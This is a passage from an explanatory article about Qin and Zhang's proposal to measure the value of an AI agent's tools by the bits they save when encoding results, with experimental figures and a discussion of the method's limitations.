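If the result must be exact, the sender uses arithmetic coding, and the message's length is the model's loss on that result, given everything the sender and receiver share. If many results are acceptable, the sender can try a fixed number of random seeds, the numbers that determine the model's random choices as it writes, and then send the index of one that produces an acceptable result. With 32 seeds, this takes five bits, plus one to indicate which method the sender used. If no seed works, the sender encodes one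 known result exactly.

The value of a tool is the number of bits it saves on average. Qin and Zhang tried this in several small experiments, including these:

| Task | Help provided | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with each line reversed | A program that reverses lines | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
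| Hidden parts of proteins | A related protein as a template | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Answers to factual questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

In the chess test, the system rescales the model's probabilities so that those of the legal moves add up to 1. A reduction in loss of 3.28 bits per move implies that the model had typically given the legal moves a combined probability of only about 0.10 (2^−3.28).

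Like bits per character, the method measures partial progress. If a tool raises the chance of producing a particular result from 2^−100 to 2^−10, it saves 90 bits, even though the success rate stays close to zero. A test that only counted successes would almost certainly miss the improvement.

This advantage shrinks when the results depend mainly on seeds. In another protein experiment, feedback from a checking program raised the success rate from 68 to 98 per cent and cut the average number of bits needed from 403 to 28. A success took about six bits, so a failure must have taken over 1,000. Nearly all the reduction therefore came from having 30 fewer failures in every 100 attempts, which the success rates already showed. Encoding the failures in fewer bits would have made the same feedback look less valuable.

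The method's scores are also harder to compare than bits per character. They depend on the tools, the number of seeds and the rule for accepting results, so two laboratories would have to agree on all three. When the results don't have to be exact copies, the method also needs a judge. In an experiment on retelling short stories, Qin and Zhang used another language model as the judge and acknowledge that its errors may have affected the outcome.

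Shared resources are a larger problem, because the score does not count their size. Leaving out a model's parameters is reasonable if the test text is new, but a search tool can fetch new information during the test. If it returned a page containing the exact answer, the score would fall almost to zero, however weak the model was. That may be fair for the whole system, but it would be a poor measure of progress in models. Qin and Zhang raise a related problem: any general version would have to limit the length of the agent's program, because its author could otherwise write the answers into it.

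The proposal is most useful for measuring how much one component adds to a system whose other parts stay fixed. It cannot yet replace the time horizon for the strongest agents. Exact coding needs token probabilities, so closed models are again a problem. The receiver must also be able to replay every tool call with the same result, which may not be possible if a call reads a live website that has since changed. The language models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, and none carried out the kind of long task that METR measures.
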